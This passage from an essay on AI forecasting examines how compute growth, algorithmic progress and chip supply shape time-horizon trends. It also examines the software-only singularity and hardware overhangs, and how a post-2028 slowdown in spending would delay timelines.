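In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress. *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the algorithms improve.

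Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If the bottom of this fraction grows faster than the top, algorithmic progress slows down. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Progress therefore settles at the rate that keeps the two in step:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Training and experimental compute then grow at the same rate, and effective compute grows (1 + λ/β) times as fast.

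The last step in the model uses a function *F* to convert effective compute into a time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at steady rates. In this model, that can happen only if each 1% increase in effective compute lengthened the time horizon by the same percentage throughout, which makes *F* a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

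Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods, so *A* is constant within a family. On logarithmic scales, a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and for 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. Even after the correction, the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

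The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. For λ/β they cite an estimate of about 0.95 at OpenAI. If training compute grows 3.65 times a year, as *h* and *s* imply, algorithms then improve by a factor of about 3.4 a year, close to the usual estimate. But this *a* falls whenever *h* or *s* does, which changes the delays:

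| Years to 1,000 times the effective compute | *a* fixed at 3 | *a* depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps growing | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Chips stop getting faster | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| No more chips, no longer runs | 4.8 | 10.3 |
| Algorithms alone | 6.3 | no steady rate |

If chips stop getting faster, the delay is now a year instead of half a year, and if spending stops growing, it is more than seven years instead of two. With no growth in compute, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress keeps slowing. The figure of 10.3 years is somewhat too high, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow after compute growth did. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that when researchers are counted as well as experiments, halving compute growth would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

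One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this forecast, AI agents complete one-month tasks half the time by 2033, instead of by 2029 on the old trend. They reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because agents reach 80% reliability later than 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slower growth.

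Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so the slowdown in this scenario comes entirely from spending. Slower progress in chips would add to the delay. So would the flattening they saw among the largest models, which increased the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven when they included it in the forecast.

### Time horizons and compute in 2026

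Time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than either of these forecasts implied. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but 130.8 days since 2023. METR's task suite then became too easy for the best models. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version with longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is a little over four weeks, or about two more doublings. At this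 pace, the best models would complete one-month tasks by the middle of 2027, two years ahead of the old trend and before the slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute begins.

Compute growth has not sped up to match the faster growth in time horizons. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, so by their model compute should have been growing about tenfold a year too. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and expects roughly the same growth in 2026 because OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year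 and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

One explanation for the fast growth, given in *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, is that developers began using a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. They started from a low level, so they could increase this kind of training much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a sizeable share of the total, which the post predicts will happen in 2026 or 2027, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, the model by Whitfill and colleagues failed during a temporary change and may work again afterwards.

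The measurements could also be wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Models could therefore pass through that range quickly without improving much. This undermines the power law for earlier models but can't explain growth in 2026, when the best models had time horizons far beyond 30 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. It found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

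It is more doubtful that the same growth holds outside benchmarks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the lag is getting longer. If real work is the right measure, more of the important progress is still to come, and a slowdown after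 2028 would delay more of it.

### Constantin's forecast of "GPT-5 in 2040"

In June 2023, Constantin published several scenarios for AI after Moore's law. In one that she thought moderately likely, stacked transistors keep the law going until 2040, and the peak speed of a GPU rises 100,000-fold. In a more pessimistic one, the speed rises 100-fold by 2030 and then stops rising. The most pessimistic scenario depends on memory instead of transistors.

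She noted that the speed at which chips read main memory had risen only 30-fold in 20 years, while their calculating speed had risen 90,000-fold. The largest models took about six months to train, and by her estimate the chips spent around two and a half of those months moving data. She assumed developers would never let that time more than double. If memory kept improving at its old rate, the compute in a training run could then grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, compared with 631-fold by 2030 on the existing trend in AI. She said the memory-limited world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040".

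OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but the name is a poor test of the forecast. GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. The forecast also fails on compute, which is a better test. She allowed for a threefold increase by 2030, but at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures, developers reached that in about eight months.

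Her calculation went wrong mainly because she assumed in a footnote that developers would keep the batch size constant. The batch size is the number of examples a model processes before it updates its parameters. A chip has to fetch each parameter from memory but can then use it for every example in the batch, so doubling the batch size doubles the arithmetic the chip does for each parameter it fetches. Developers can also spread the work over more chips, each with its own memory, so the total flow of data rises with the number of chips.

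Memory has also improved faster than the trend Constantin used. The 2.4-fold gain in bandwidth from Blackwell to Rubin took two years, but would have taken about five at the old rate. She had mentioned high-bandwidth memory but thought its price and heat would hold it back. The price mattered less than she expected because AI companies were willing to pay it.

She was right that developers could keep up the trend until 2030 only by using far more chips and spending far more money, and they have done both. She also expected that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which she put at 60 to 150 times the compute, might take until the end of the decade. With compute growing 5 times a year, such a jump takes two and a half to three years. Like many forecasters of hardware limits, she identified a real obstacle but underestimated how many ways engineers had to get around it.

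### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve algorithms so fast that the supply of chips hardly matters, a scenario sometimes called the software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their main model, only experiments limit algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference.

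In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that the acceleration of AI progress had begun. It relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, from which the group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

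Daniel Kokotajlo and the other forecasters in his group now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, previously gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

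The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show that research can speed up without more chips, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the same time. Whether it can depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Economists' models of research make this precise. Whitfill and colleagues give a version in which both experiments and research labour *L* matter:

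d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × (*E*^(1−α) × *L*^α)^λ

where α is the weight of labour. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its output grows in proportion to *A*, since better algorithms allow the same chips to run more or smarter researchers. With a fixed supply of chips, *E* stays constant, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(αλ−β). Progress then speeds up by itself if

α × (λ/β) > 1

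and slows down if the product is less than 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which give 0.64. By these figures, automated research would make progress faster at first but gradually lose momentum unless the supply of chips grew.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve by a factor of 10 each year instead of 3, their growth rate is 2.1 times as high (ln 10 / ln 3). The same research effort would then have produced more than twice as much progress, so λ/β roughly doubles and the product rises to about 1.3. Automated research would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough to say whether the product is above or below 1.

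Epoch AI's Ho points out that such published estimates often rely on the old figure of 3, which makes them too low. But they also leave out methods that help only at scale. That would make them too high if much of past progress came from bigger training runs, because researchers would then deserve less of the credit. Ho came to think a software-only explosion was less likely than before, though still possible, and put the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year at about 15%.

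Coordination may be another limit. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, listed by Epoch AI, that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. However, data may matter more than scale. Ho thinks better training data explains many recent gains, and automated researchers might produce more of it, including new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, without larger training runs.

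Even a brief acceleration could take AI past important milestones before a hardware slowdown took effect. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the chips TSMC makes in 2030 won't affect when the first superhuman AI researcher arrives, though they would affect how many copies of it companies could run.

### Would slower hardware only postpone a jump?

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that developers are not yet using to its full potential. If one exists, AI can improve suddenly when something lets developers make fuller use of it, such as a new method or the end of a ban on large training runs. People who worry about overhangs argue that attempts to slow AI may only delay progress and make it more abrupt.

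The argument works best against limits on training. If governments stopped developers from training larger models for two years while the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the total would be 6.8 times as large by the end. A developer whose share hadn't changed could immediately run a training job 6.8 times as large as before. Better algorithms from those two years would add to the jump.

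If an accident or a war stopped chip production for two years, developers would have no stock of unused chips to draw on afterwards and would have to wait for factories to produce the missing ones. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress would be delayed too, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than they had expected. Both the chips and the algorithms would arrive about two years late.

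A smaller jump is still possible. While chips were scarce, researchers could invent methods that work well only on large runs, then benefit from several at once when chips became plentiful. Leading developers could also take computing power from others. By You's estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew by a third more each year than the world's, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% in five. Taking compute from others can therefore hide a slowdown in chip production for a few years, until little is left to take.

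### What do current forecasts assume after 2028?

You expects the largest developers to run out of that reserve within a few years. Their compute can then grow only about as fast as the world's supply, which factories and EUV machines limit. He puts total investment in AI chips and data centres at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Suppose that it is $1 trillion in 2027 and that developers want the supply of new computing power to grow fourfold each year from then on. If chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, investment has to grow 2.7 times a year:

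$1 trillion × 2.7³ ≈ $19 trillion in 2030

That is about a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Without improvement in price-performance, the figure would be $64 trillion. You concludes that such growth is possible only if AI speeds up the whole economy. He doesn't predict a sudden stop, because chips would keep improving and a company can train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's success in paying for its expansion that money isn't the immediate obstacle, at least for the leaders.

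Forecasts of AI's abilities take this slowdown into account to very different degrees.

The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any speed-up from automated research, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would delay them further.

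They then moved their dates earlier, mostly for other reasons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the time horizon he thought such an AI would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

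Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group's model uses these time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. They consider this method weak because nobody knows which time horizon is enough, or whether any is. In August they added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money AI companies earn. Because the median date now falls around the time when compute growth is due to slow, the slowdown mainly affects the later half of their forecast.

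Benjamin Todd also relied on current trends continuing when he argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030. He expected pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer thinking at the time of use and better software around the models to all keep producing gains through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that all four had done so up to October 2026, and that his numerical forecasts for the end of the year had been too low.

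| Forecast | Growth in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Slows after about 2028 | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Slows, no date given | Later than late 2027 to mid-2029, before any speed-up from automated research |
| Epoch AI (You), May 2026 | Leading developers slow to the world's rate within a few years | No date, but no sudden stop |
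| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Matters little before the milestone | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

### A long tail after 2030

If compute grows quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, human-level AI is more likely to arrive in any given year before the slowdown than in any given year after it. Suppose, for example, that human-level AI needs between 1 and 10¹² times today's effective compute, and that the requirement is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range. The chance of reaching human-level AI in a given year is then proportional to the number of factors of ten by which effective compute grows that year.

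At recent rates, with algorithms that depend on compute, effective compute grows by a factor of about 12.5 a year, or 1.1 factors of ten. That gives a 9% chance each year. If developers stop adding chips and lengthening runs at the end of 2030, but chips continue to get 1.41 times as fast each year, effective compute then grows by a factor of only 1.95 a year, and the yearly chance falls to 2.4%.

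| | No slowdown | Spending stops growing after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 37% | 37% |
| Date with a 50% chance | mid-2032 | mid-2036 |
| Date with a 90% chance | late 2036 | early 2053 |

The slowdown delays the median by four years and the 90% date by about 16. The range of requirements is only an illustration. A forecaster who thinks AI is already close to human level would put far more of the probability before 2030, and an acceleration driven by software alone would also bring the later dates forward. But anyone who accepts a slowdown and reaches 2031 without human-level AI should expect to wait much longer than they would have predicted from progress in the 2020s.

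Chip improvement matters far more after 2030 than before. If chips improved only half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or by a factor of 1.19 a year, the yearly chance before 2030 would fall from 9% to about 8%, because most of the growth in compute then comes from spending. After 2030, when chips are the only source of growth in compute, the yearly chance would fall by half, from 2.4% to 1.2%.
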